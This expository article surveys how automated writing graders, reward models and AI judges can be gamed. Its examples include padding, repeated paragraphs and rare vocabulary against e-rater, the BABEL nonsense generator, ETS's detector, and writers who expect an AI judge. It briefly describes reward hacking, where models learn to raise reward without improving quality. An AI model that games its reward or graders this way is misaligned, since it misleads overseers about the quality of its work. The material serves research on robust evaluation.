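# Gaming of automated graders of writing by people and by AI models

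## How machines score writing and how scores separate from quality

Automated grading of writing uses computer programs to score texts that human readers would otherwise score. It began with school essays in the 1960s. Programs now also mark short test answers, sort job and college applications, and score the output of AI models. Developers use the scores of model output to train those models, so a flaw in the grader can end up in their prose.

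In testing, the construct is the ability or quality that a score should measure. For writing, it usually includes communicative quality, which is how well a text serves its intended readers by being clear, true, relevant and worth reading. No program measures this directly, so graders rely on proxies, which are measurable features, such as length or rare words, that go along with the construct in ordinary texts. A writer who learns what the proxies are can work on those to raise the score without improving the quality it should measure, which is called gaming.

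### Four kinds of grader

The oldest automated graders are feature-based scorers, which count features of a text and weight them to match human scores. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces them to Project Essay Grade, which Ellis Page introduced in 1966. Page's program used linear regression to predict human scores from a weighted sum of surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. A feature can get a large weight without making writing better, as long as it correlates with those scores. Later systems such as e-rater count many more features. Since the 2010s, neural networks have learned their own features from scored essays, as *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) recounts, but they too learn whatever predicts human scores.

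An AI judge is a language model asked to assess a text, often with a rubric, a written list of criteria with levels or points. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, gave each model the essay question, the rubric, the range of marks and the essay, and asked for a number with a short explanation. Some rubrics call for one overall mark and others for a mark on each trait, such as organisation or grammar. Much of the judge's appeal is that it needs no scored essays beforehand, but this also means that nobody has fitted its marks to those of human raters. Some scorers combine language models with statistical methods. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, describe one in which language models check an answer for specified behaviour, such as a proposal for resolving a conflict, and a regression turns the findings into a score.

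The same language model can instead compare two texts and pick the better one. To get from many such choices to a scale, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model. In the form that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from, each text has a hidden strength p, and A beats B with probability pA/(pA + pB). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r gives the usual formula:

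P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(rB − rA))

Suppose text A has a Bradley-Terry score of 2 and text B has a score of 1. A should then win 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, of their comparisons. With a gap of 2 points A should win about 88%, and with no gap 50%. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because the formula uses only the gap. A Bradley-Terry score therefore measures how a text compares with the others, not whether any of them is good.

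Reward models are trained with this formula. Developers collect pairs of answers and record which one a person prefers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that they then take a pretrained language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. They train the model to give preferred answers higher numbers than rejected ones. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the person's choice, which is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. The finished reward model supplies the scores for training another model, called the policy.

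People who choose between answers don't usually record why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the label on a pair shows which answer won but not which of its qualities decided the choice, so the reward model has to rely on statistical patterns across similar pairs and tends to pick up surface correlations. The standard example is length. A longer answer is more likely to contain what the annotator wanted, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the resulting bias among the limits of Bradley-Terry reward models, along with the compression of every quality into one number, which lets strength on one dimension offset weakness on another.

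*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when people's preferences do not exactly match the formula used to fit a reward model, the best-fitting scores depend on which texts were used in the fitting. A single cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, is enough to cause this mismatch. Such a reward model is strictly a grader for one population of texts, and a policy in training leaves that population when it begins to write differently.

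### Agreement with human scores

Testing organisations accept or reject a grader mainly by comparing its marks with those of human raters on the same essays. The simplest statistic is exact agreement, the share of essays to which program and person give the same mark. It takes no account of how far apart the other marks are. For that, researchers use quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, write as

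QWK = 1 − (sum of w × O)/(sum of w × E)

Here O is the number of essays with a given pair of marks, and E is the number expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each mark. The weight w is the squared distance between the two marks, divided by the squared length of the scale. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Exact agreement measures how often two scores match, while quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose a person and a program each score 100 essays from 0 to 2, and both give 25 zeros, 50 ones and 25 twos. They agree on 80 essays, so exact agreement is 80%. If they differ by one point on each of the other 20, and each difference has a weight of 1/4, the weighted disagreement is 5, against 25 expected by chance, and QWK is 0.80. If they differ by two points on those 20, each difference has a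 weight of 1, so the weighted disagreement is 20 and QWK drops to 0.20. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* includes both statistics among its evaluation metrics.

A QWK or correlation of 0.70 is the common threshold for use in a real test. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* that a program at that level accounts for roughly half of the variance in the marks. Trained scoring programs reach this threshold. On eight sets of American school essays known as ASAP, Uto found an average QWK of 0.754 between two human raters, 0.752 for a standard neural scorer and 0.817 for a stronger one tested under slightly different conditions. In most cases, the stronger program was predicting the average or sum of the two raters' marks, which is easier to predict than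 one rater's mark because the raters' individual errors partly cancel. Its higher QWK therefore does not show that it reads better than a person.

AI judges without such training agree with human scorers less consistently. Li and colleagues gathered 65 studies, most of them on GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which newer models have long since replaced, and found QWK values from 0.00 to 0.97. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) pooled 890 results on scoring schoolchildren's short answers. Some of the tasks that human scorers found easiest were the hardest for language models, which suggests that people and models respond to different things in an answer even when they give it the same mark.

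A high QWK can mislead even when the answers are honest. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test item with a QWK of 0.86 and almost no difference between the average human and automated marks. They also checked how well the program predicted an answer's true score, which is the average over all the raters who might have marked it. Its error was only a quarter smaller than the error from giving every answer the mean score.

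The larger problem is that a validation sample normally consists of texts by people who were not writing for that particular program. In such texts, length, vocabulary, organisation and sound argument tend to be correlated, so a scorer that tracks only the first two can agree closely with a rater who considers all four. People writing to exploit the grader can increase length and use more advanced vocabulary without improving organisation or argument. The agreement figure doesn't show how the scorer handles such writing, because the sample contains little or none of it.

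Kabra and colleagues produced such cases on purpose by altering ASAP essays by up to 25%. They added song lyrics, false statements, irrelevant encyclopedia lines or repeats of the essay's own sentences, and in other tests deleted lines or broke the grammar. Human raters and five scorers that were then among the best, one feature-based and four neural, marked the essays before and after the changes. The human raters without exception thought the altered versions were worse and took off about 3 to 4 points on a ten-point scale. The programs took off between 0 and 2 points in some tests and added a point in others. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) also describes the opposite failure, in which small, well-chosen changes can shift a score a great deal.

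Some graders are harder to fool. Walsh and Ivan took 545 answers to a test of personal and professional skills and pasted a second copy of each after the first. An earlier neural scorer had given such doubled texts 0.93 points more on a scale of 1 to 6. Their own system, built on language models, gave the doubled answers a lower average score, 2.82 instead of 3.11 on a scale of 1 to 5. However, adding one stock sentence about approaching the situation respectfully raised the average to 3.28. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) tested attempts to manipulate language models that check answers against a reference answer, and nearly all of them made answers pass less often than plain ones.

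In these experiments, a scorer's agreement with human raters does not show whether it can be gamed. Walsh and Ivan's system had matched trained raters about as well as the raters matched each other, but so have scorers that rewarded padding. Testers have to alter the texts and score them again, a procedure that Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019) patented through the testing company ETS in *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines*. This catches only the tricks that the testers think of. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) trains graders on gamed answers to make them more robust, but acknowledges that its examples are simulated and that real candidates may do something else.

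### Goodhart's law

The general principle is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It comes from a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, in which Charles Goodhart remarked that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern made it popular, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail when it becomes a target.

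Regressional Goodhart can occur even when nobody games the grader. A score is quality plus some noise, so selecting the highest scores selects for both good writing and lucky noise. Suppose a scholarship committee picks essays by machine score, and quality and noise vary equally. An essay that scores 4 points above average is then expected to be only 2 points above average in quality. The committee still does better than it would by drawing lots, but this depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the effect stays weak with normally distributed noise, while noise with a thicker tail than quality (modelled as a power law) can make score and quality negatively correlated among the very top scores. A grader that is usually accurate but on rare occasions makes very large errors is therefore worrying, because the essays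 it overrates most fill the top of its list.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes texts beyond the range where people have observed the link between the proxy and quality. In one ASAP set that Mathew and colleagues used, the essays averaged 410 words, and the longer ones got much higher human marks. Those essays provide no evidence about the quality of a 4,000-word essay, but a scorer with a positive weight on length will still give it a high mark.

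Causal Goodhart occurs when someone tries to improve an outcome by raising a proxy that correlates with it but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as its example. Informative answers may be both longer and better, but making an answer longer does not make it informative. A teacher makes this mistake in good faith if she notices that high-scoring essays are long and tells the class to write 200 more words.

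In adversarial Goodhart, another person manipulates a measure to serve their own goals. For example, candidates for English tests memorise template essays and fill in the topic. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (2025) includes an example that opens with "a colossal upsurge in the number of people" who hold some belief about the question's topic. The grader then scores advanced vocabulary and tidy organisation that the candidate may be unable to produce without the template.

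Manheim and Garrabrant note that these forms often occur together. The adversarial outcome can also occur without deliberate scheming. Training strengthens whatever behavior raises the reward, so a model can learn to raise its reward without improving the intended quality. Researchers call this reward hacking.

### An example with two writers

Suppose a grader scores a text by adding one point per 100 words to its quality. Writer A's text has quality 7 and 300 words, so it scores 10. Writer B's has quality 5 and 400 words, so it scores 9. The grader ranks the two correctly, and it would appear accurate if tested on a sample of such pairs.

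B now pads the essay to 700 words. The padding bores the reader and obscures the argument, so quality falls to 4. The score is 4 + 7 = 11, and B overtakes A. B gained 3 points for length and lost 1 for quality, and padding will keep raising the score as long as each additional 100 words lowers quality by less than one point. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the predicted chance that A beats B falls from 73% to 27%, whereas on quality alone it rises from 88% to 95%.

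A can reply in kind. If A also pads to 700 words and loses a point, A scores 13 and leads again. The ranking is once more correct, and both essays are worse than they were at the start. A check on rankings alone would miss that loss entirely. (Subtracting the effect of length, as some chatbot leaderboards do, would remove this particular incentive and leave any others in place.)

### What counts as gaming

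B's padding is gaming in the ordinary sense. *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024), written for Pearson's PTE English test, defines gaming as "construct-irrelevant response strategies that misrepresent or obscure a test taker's true ability". The word "strategies" implies intent. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* does not count every off-topic answer as gaming, because the candidate may have misread the question or typed into the wrong box.

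Gaming is deliberate, but a grader can also give the wrong score to an essay written in good faith. Mathew and colleagues found that AI judges scored short, undeveloped essays higher than human raters did, and scored well-developed essays with minor spelling or grammar mistakes lower. The models they tested range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 mini, so the size of the error may be out of date. Once pupils hear that undeveloped essays score well, they can exploit the error by writing them on purpose.

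Teaching to the test is harder to classify. Hughes and Clesham treat test preparation, and the effect of tests on teaching, separately from gaming, with good reason. Pupils who practise stating their claim in the first paragraph will score higher and write essays that are easier to follow. Teaching them to insert "in the final analysis" because a program gives credit for such phrases does not help readers. Much coaching falls between these two examples. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains general test-taking skill, which may make scores on two tests less closely correlated without necessarily leaving the pupils worse off.

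Real improvement raises the score by raising the quality. Suppose that B, instead of padding, had kept to 400 words and rewritten the argument until its quality reached 7. The score would have been 7 + 4 = 11, the same as the padded version's. (It would also have beaten A's equally good essay by a point, which is grader error.) Because the two scores are the same, someone has to read both versions to tell which got better and which got worse.

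## The e-rater essay scorer and essays written to fool it

E-rater is the feature-based essay scorer of Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation that runs the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and the TOEFL, an English test. ETS has used e-rater since 1999 and scores millions of essays with it, in both exams and practice software. ETS also publishes research on how the program works. Experts whom ETS invited to try to fool e-rater, and a critic who wanted to show that it cannot judge writing, have used that knowledge to produce essays that it scores too highly.

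### From essay to score

An essay first goes through filters that ETS calls advisories. These flag text that is off topic, very repetitive, or unusually short or long, because e-rater's score for such text would be unreliable. In important exams a flagged essay normally goes to a human reader.

The program then measures eleven features of the essay, according to Ezzo and Bridgeman's *Overview of Automated Scoring for the GRE® General Test*, a chapter in a 2014 ETS collection of research on the GRE. Four cover grammar, usage, mechanics and style, and together detect more than 30 kinds of error. Others measure how rare and how long the words are, and whether the writer uses prepositions and common word pairings correctly. Two more compare the essay's vocabulary with that of other essays on the same question.

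E-rater measures "organisation" by counting the discourse elements in an essay, such as a thesis, a main point or a conclusion, and "development" by averaging the length of those elements. Neither feature judges the argument, although their names suggest otherwise. Multiplying the two gives roughly the length of the essay, so a scorer that rewards both also rewards length.

ETS uses linear regression, as Page did, to fit the features' weights to human scores. For the GRE, it built and tested its models on more than 750,000 essays. A new essay's score is the weighted sum of its features.

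Because e-rater adds up feature scores, strength on one feature can make up for weakness on another. Suppose a scorer starts at 1 point and rates four features from 0 to 10. It adds 0.15 points per unit for organisation and for vocabulary, and 0.1 per unit for grammar and for content, so a perfect essay scores 6. An essay with 0 for content and full marks on everything else still scores 5. A person who found that the essay made no sense would give it a 1 without weighing the other features. When ETS researchers asked experts to rescore essays on which e-rater and human readers had disagreed, they noticed that the experts applied rules and conditions, whereas e-rater only added.

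The GRE version gives even less weight to content than this example. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a program designed so that one set of weights could serve every question in an exam. ETS chose such a model for the GRE. It leaves out the two features that compare an essay's vocabulary with that of other essays on the same question, so apart from the filters, nothing in the model depends on which question the candidate was answering. On essays that argue for a position, the model's scores correlated at 0.79 with a human reader's, while two human readers' scores correlated at 0.74. Adding the vocabulary comparison raised the model's correlation only to 0.80. The ETS researchers concluded that the human readers had not given content much weight, but the result would look the same if comparing vocabulary were a poor way to measure content.

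### The program and the human reader

Until September 2023 the GRE had two half-hour writing tasks, and it now has one. In the "issue" task candidates defended a position, and in the "argument" task they assessed somebody else's reasoning. Two people originally scored each essay on a scale of 1 to 6. In 2008 ETS replaced the second person with e-rater, but only as a check. If e-rater's score was within half a point of the human score, the human score stood. If it wasn't, a second person read the essay and ETS averaged the two human scores. ETS expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need a second human reader.

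Under this rule, e-rater's score never counted toward the final score. If a candidate had fooled the program but not the reader, the essay would only have gone to another reader. This was ETS's main defence against gaming. Its researchers conceded that clever nonsense could fool such systems, but replied that critics had overlooked the human reader.

But there was a statistical case for giving e-rater a substantial share of the score. Using data from 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing test twice, ETS checked how well different ways of scoring one sitting predicted the result of the other. The table shows the share of predictions that fell within half a point. Its figures come from the same ETS collection as Ezzo and Bridgeman's chapter.

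| Scoring of each essay | Within half a point |
|---|---|
| One human reader | 72.9% |
| One human reader, with e-rater as a check | 75.5% |
| Two human readers | 76.6% |
| One human reader combined with e-rater | 77.7% |

In *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) argued for combining the human and e-rater scores instead of using e-rater only to check the human score. Perelman (2020) reported in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that by 2020 ETS told candidates on its website that it averaged the two scores when they closely agreed.

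Averaging the human and e-rater scores when they closely agree lets a candidate gain a little by fooling e-rater. Suppose close agreement still means within half a point. If the human reader gives an essay 4, and padding lifts e-rater's score from 4 to 4.5, the average rises to 4.25. A larger increase would bring in a second reader and cancel the gain. The method that predicts best for ordinary candidates is therefore also a little easier to game. ETS still gives GRE essays an e-rater score, but the scoring section of its *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025) contains no rule for combining it with a human score.

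### The "Stumping e-rater" study

While ETS was still considering e-rater for the GRE, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (*Stumping E-Rater*, 2001) invited specialists in writing, linguistics, language testing and software to try to fool it. Twenty-seven people took part, including linguistics professors, students and ETS's own writing assessment staff.

The organisers gave the writers a description of e-rater's general approach, its specific techniques and the cue words it looked for. They gave each writer two GRE questions and asked for two essays on each, one that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low, along with the writer's reasons for expecting those scores.

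Powers and colleagues judged whether e-rater scored an essay too high or too low by comparing its score with the average of two trained readers' scores. Both readers scored every essay by the normal GRE criteria. They knew the general purpose of the study but not what the writer of any essay was attempting. Powers and colleagues received 63 essays, and the writers had made predictions for 54 of them.

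| Writer's aim | Essays | Error in the intended direction | Error of 1 point or more | Error of 2 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score too high | 30 | 26 | 20 | 8 |
| Score too low | 24 | 10 | 6 | 3 |

Writers who tried to raise a score succeeded 87% of the time, and those who tried to lower one succeeded 42% of the time. Half-point errors mean little, because the two human readers gave the same score to only 52% of the essays, but errors of two or three points on a six-point scale are serious. Across all 63 essays, the two readers' scores correlated at 0.82 with each other, while e-rater's correlated at 0.42 with one reader's and 0.37 with the other's.

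The largest errors came from essays that repeated the same paragraphs, word for word or with small changes. E-rater also overrated essays that rambled or missed the point but had relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement by the National Council of Teachers of English, adds some detail from the original report. Some essays that got a 6 from e-rater and very low scores from people simply agreed with the argument they were supposed to analyse. E-rater underrated some essays with subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions.

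Some of the score inflation may have occurred without any trick. In a related ETS study from about the same time, e-rater was less likely than human readers to give very high or very low scores. A scorer that stays near the middle will overrate very bad essays, which several of the writers had produced on purpose. But this tendency would not explain a score of 6.

The study also partly tests what people trying to fool a scorer gain from knowing how it works. It had no comparison group of writers who had received no description, so it cannot separate the value of the information from the writers' own skill. The most successful strategy, repeating a paragraph, seems not to require knowledge of the program, because anybody who suspects that long essays score higher could think of it. A list of cue words is harder to guess. Four of the 30 attempts to inflate a score failed even though the writers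 had the description.

ETS also benefited from the disclosure, because the essays exposed faults that agreement statistics on ordinary essays had not. *Stumping e-rater*, a later summary by Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014), reports that ETS added flags for essays of this kind to later versions of e-rater. When ETS prepared e-rater for the GRE, the program's advisories caught 96% of the issue essays and 93% of the argument essays that human readers had scored 0.

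### BABEL

Les Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at MIT, had already fooled essay scorers with essays he wrote himself. Defenders of the technology replied that an expert writer could do this but a student could not. Perelman explains in *BABEL Generator* that he responded by using a computer program, which had less intelligence than any student, to write the essays. He and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman, wrote the program in 2014, meeting once a week for four weeks. They called it the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL.

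BABEL takes up to three keywords and produces an essay of grammatical-looking sentences full of long, rare words. A typical sentence is "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." The team based the design largely on the features described in Attali and Burstein's published account of e-rater. The essays also got high scores from the three other scoring engines the team could access. Pearson had refused a journalist's request to let Perelman try its engine.

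Perelman submitted the essays to ETS's paid practice site for the GRE, where e-rater scores essays without a human reader. Of 38 scored essays, 16 received the top mark of 6, 18 received a 5, and four received a 4. The site's automatic comments on one essay included praise for its "clear and insightful position on the issue". No candidate could have got these results in the real exam, where a person also reads the essay.

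Since every essay was nonsense, differences in their scores cannot reflect differences in argument. The scores closely follow length. The four essays that scored 4 were the four shortest, at 481 to 536 words. None of the ten essays under 890 words got a 6, while 16 of the 28 longer ones did. Another essay, at 1,071 words, got no score because it exceeded e-rater's limit. ETS had raised that limit from 800 to 1,000 words after finding that many GRE essays in this range had earned the top score. Candidates who write 950 words in half an hour are often good writers, but BABEL's essays reached similar lengths without being well written.

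Perelman compares e-rater to a visitor who sees a room lined with books and assumes that the owner is well read. The visitor will usually be right, but an interior decorator can buy books by the foot. E-rater, he argues, similarly treats rare words and long paragraphs as signs of good writing. In his view, writing transfers meaning from one mind to another, so a program whose scores do not depend on meaning cannot be measuring writing. He adds that e-rater gives high scores to the kind of prose that style guides have warned against for a century.

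The BABEL scores establish that a high score from e-rater does not guarantee that a text communicates anything. Whether the score carries information about candidates who are trying to write well is a separate question, and ETS had evidence on it. About 1,700 prospective graduate students wrote GRE essays and also handed in papers from their courses. Trained readers then marked the papers. E-rater's scores on the GRE essays correlated at 0.24 with those marks, against 0.31 for a single human reader's scores. With the grades that professors had given the same papers, the figures were 0.12 and 0.13. So e-rater's scores did say something about how these students wrote elsewhere, only a little less than a human reader's did. (Neither said much.)

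Perelman's conclusion that e-rater should have no part in important exams therefore also assumes that candidates will learn to produce the features it measures without writing well. He thinks they will, because teachers teach what earns high test scores.

### The BABEL detector

ETS responded with a program that recognises BABEL essays. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, first generated more than 100,000 of them, on 100 questions from exams for graduate school, teacher training and English proficiency. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5, and none set off an advisory. The 2016 version, which had new features for coherence and grammatical phrasing, lowered many scores on the graduate-school tasks to 3 but changed nothing on a task that asks candidates to compare two sources.

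Cahill and colleagues then collected real candidates' essays on the same questions, chosen to have e-rater scores similar to those of the BABEL essays. They trained a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees, on 80% of the two sets. It made no mistakes on the remaining 41,260 essays.

The classifier used only the features that had earned BABEL its high scores. Under e-rater's regression, rarer vocabulary keeps adding to the score, whereas a decision tree can learn that vocabulary beyond a certain rarity never occurs in a real candidate's essay. On that feature, the BABEL essays and the real ones had practically no overlap in any of the five tasks. This is a clear case of extremal Goodhart, because ETS had fitted the weights to ordinary essays and BABEL's word choice was far outside their range.

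Cahill and colleagues also ran their detector on 434,656 essays from real exams to see how often it would flag honest candidates. It flagged 90 essays, or fewer than one in 4,800. (The abstract's figure of 76 covers only the source-comparison task.) Human readers had given 89 of the 90 the lowest score or no score, and the other a 2. The paper reproduces one flagged essay, which is full of misspellings and oddly chosen long words.

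Another, more general method measures whether the words in an essay belong together. It represents each word as a list of 300 numbers, based on the words that appear near it in a huge collection of news text, and then averages the similarity between all pairs of words in the essay. This measure comes closer to detecting the real fault of BABEL essays, which is incoherence, because replacing the rare words in a BABEL sentence with common ones does not make it coherent. On four of the tasks, the most cohesive BABEL essays were only as cohesive as the least cohesive real ones. On the source-comparison task, the two groups overlapped considerably, so a cut-off would have flagged honest candidates.

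Perelman replied that the detector solves a problem that does not exist, because he had built BABEL for research and nobody can run it in an exam hall. Candidates can still memorise long words and pad their sentences, and he expects such essays to pass the detector. ETS had added a check for one source of nonsense but left the scoring much as it was, and Perelman pointed out that the newer e-rater still gave BABEL essays middling to high scores.

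Cahill and colleagues agree with much of this. They call BABEL an extreme case that no student is likely to reproduce in a test, and they expect essays that mix some nonsense with reasonable text to be harder to catch. Their detector flagged 90 of 434,656 essays, and human readers had already put nearly all of those 90 at the bottom of the scale. This supports Perelman on the main point, since such a detector adds little in an exam. It is more useful on practice sites, where users can paste in anything, no human reads the essay, and the program can report a 0.

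### What candidates do in real exams

ETS researchers call ways of gaming a test "construct-irrelevant response strategies". These include padding, memorised passages and impressive words added for decoration. Bejar and colleagues at ETS tested the last of these in 2014. Cahill and colleagues summarise the experiment, in which Bejar's team replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, as a candidate with a memorised list might. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same e-rater score. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. His own essays are at the other extreme, and a well-coached candidate would fall between the two.

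Results for one scorer don't carry over to another. In 2014 Higgins and Heilman lengthened answers, or added words from the question or general academic vocabulary, to test three of the best open-source programs for marking short answers. Some of these simple changes had large effects, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the program and couldn't be predicted from its design alone.

The best evidence about real candidates concerns memorised text. E-rater gave GRE issue essays from mainland China an average score of 3.74, while human raters gave them 3.29. The difference was much smaller for other Asian countries, and even for Taiwan, where candidates share the language. The ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools in mainland China had students memorise long, generic, grammatically correct passages. Human raters mark such passages down when they don't fit the question, but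 e-rater gives them credit. The gap for mainland China was smaller on argument essays, where ready-made passages are harder to fit in.

A second ETS study, in the same collection as Ezzo and Bridgeman's chapter, complicates the memorisation explanation. It covered 4,005 issue essays from mainland China and again found a gap of close to half a point. These essays were longer than average and scored better on organisation and vocabulary, but had more errors of grammar, usage and mechanics. Faultless memorised passages should have reduced the errors, although candidates may well surround them with weaker sentences. Experts rescored the essays on which people and e-rater disagreed most, and concluded that e-rater penalised language errors too lightly and gave too much credit for length. Both faults would raise the score of a candidate who wrote a long essay with many mistakes and had memorised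 nothing. Memorisation is a plausible explanation, but group averages can't show how many candidates did it.

E-rater's errors also lowered the scores of people who were not trying to fool it. On argument essays, African American candidates averaged 3.3 from human readers and 3.1 from e-rater. Perelman attributes this gap to e-rater being good at detecting non-standard verb forms but poor at detecting wrong articles and prepositions.

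Human readers can spot coaching partly because they read many essays in a row. Perelman cites placement essays written decades ago at Brooklyn College, where readers found a batch that all used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. A program that scores each essay separately cannot detect this. ETS therefore compares essays with one another. According to its *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores*, trained analysts review every GRE essay with software that detects similar text.

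ETS has also changed the questions. Two candidates may see the same argument, but one must examine its unstated assumptions and the other must say what questions need to be answered before acting on it. An essay prepared for the general topic then does only part of the task. English tests face the same problem with memorised templates, which count as gaming under Hughes and Clesham's definition for Pearson's PTE.

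NCTE objected in 2013 that a scorer open to gaming separates students by whether they know the tricks. Perelman makes a similar complaint about the GRE. ETS tells candidates that e-rater identifies "essay features related to writing proficiency", wording it still used in 2025, and he considers this useless to them. Test-preparation companies know which features count, so only candidates who can pay for a course find out. Perelman wants ETS to tell everyone, which would be fairer but would also give every candidate a reason to write for the proxies. Either way, candidates gain little from knowing what e-rater rewards if a human reader who dislikes padding has to agree with the score.

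### Newer scorers

Newer scorers work on the whole text instead of a short list of features. They resist some of the old tricks, but other tricks work on them. Repeating paragraphs was the most effective strategy against e-rater in 2001, but repetition lowered the marks from Walsh and Ivan's scorer. Adding a stock sentence still raised that scorer's marks, and some GPT models have rated fluent literary nonsense highly.

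One defence is adversarial training, which means training the grader on gamed answers. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* applies it to short answers in medical education. The BABEL detector also trains on gamed examples, but it flags the essay instead of correcting the score. Both learn from examples that researchers supply. The detector's perfect result came on essays from the same generator that produced its training data, so it doesn't show how well the detector would do on essays from a different generator, let alone on one by a student who writes half an essay and pads the rest.

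Adversarial training could also lead a scorer to penalize honest candidates whose answers resemble gamed ones. A weak student may repeat a point after running out of ideas, and a nervous one may rely on stock phrases. Developers can check for this only by running the scorer on many ordinary answers and comparing its scores with human ones, as Cahill and colleagues did.

Generative AI has since produced essays that e-rater overrates, though nobody designed them to fool it. Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, reports on a study in which e-rater scored AI-generated GRE essays higher than trained readers did. The essays had excellent grammar, structure and word choice but were often weaker in reasoning and evidence. ETS had fitted e-rater's weights to human writing, in which good language and good reasoning tend to occur together, but an AI model can produce good language without good reasoning.

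Hao, a research director at ETS, writes that this reflects a change in the assumption behind e-rater, not a flaw in e-rater itself. But BABEL had already broken that assumption twelve years earlier. The practical danger is smaller in supervised exams, where candidates have no access to AI, than in homework and other unsupervised writing. Hao reports that detectors can identify AI-generated essays with high accuracy but will need constant updating as new models appear.

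He also wants future scorers to give more weight to evidence, analysis and the strength of the argument. In 2011, after reviewing the disputed GRE essays, ETS researchers had already listed argumentation among the features to add. In 2020, ETS still described the evaluation of arguments as ongoing research.

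## Writers who are told that an AI will judge them

Those who fooled e-rater mostly knew how it worked, but many writers know only that a machine will read their text and have to guess what will score well. Several experiments have given people the same task and told some to expect a human judge and others an AI. Any difference between the two groups' writing arises before the judging, so it depends on what the writers believe about AI.

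### The caption experiment

Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) ran the experiment in *When an AI Judges Your Work* in November 2024 with 208 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Each person wrote captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs of everyday scenes, such as a vendor squeezing oranges. The captions had to be interesting, effortful and accurate. Participants received $8 for taking part, plus $1 for every caption that ranked in the top 30% for its image.

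Almog and colleagues randomly told 105 participants that ChatGPT would judge their captions and 103 that a graduate student would. Neither group knew about the other, and a reminder at the bottom of the page named the judge throughout. Captions competed for the bonus only against others with the same judge, so a participant who thought ChatGPT was a lenient grader had no reason to try less hard, because it would be equally lenient with everyone else.

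ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and three graduate students then graded all the captions, regardless of which kind of judge the writer had expected. They gave each caption 0 to 3 points per criterion, for a maximum of 9.

| Average per caption | Writer expected a human | Writer expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Writing time | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Share with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
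| Grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Grade from the students | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who expected ChatGPT to judge their captions wrote about 10% more in about 10% less time. The share of their captions that included pasted text was also 9.7 percentage points higher. Almog and colleagues treat pasting as the main sign of help from outside tools.

The students and ChatGPT appear to disagree about quality. On average, the students rated the captions written for ChatGPT a tenth of a point higher, but only two of the three preferred them, and the difference is small for a sample of 208 writers. ChatGPT gave higher ratings to the captions written for humans, even though their writers did not know that it would read them.

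### Holding length fixed

The students and ChatGPT both gave longer captions higher grades. An additional 100 characters was associated with about 1 more point from the students and half a point more from ChatGPT. The captions written for ChatGPT were 22 characters longer than the others, so their length predicted grades 0.22 points higher from the students and 0.11 points higher from ChatGPT. The students graded them only 0.10 points higher, which was 0.12 less than predicted, and ChatGPT graded them 0.27 points lower, which was 0.38 less than predicted.

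Almog and colleagues estimate the loss for captions of a given length at 12.1% to 20.5% of a standard deviation, depending on whether the students or GPT-4o graded them and on GPT-4o's prompt and settings. All the estimates are statistically significant at the 5% level after accounting for each person having written 20 captions.

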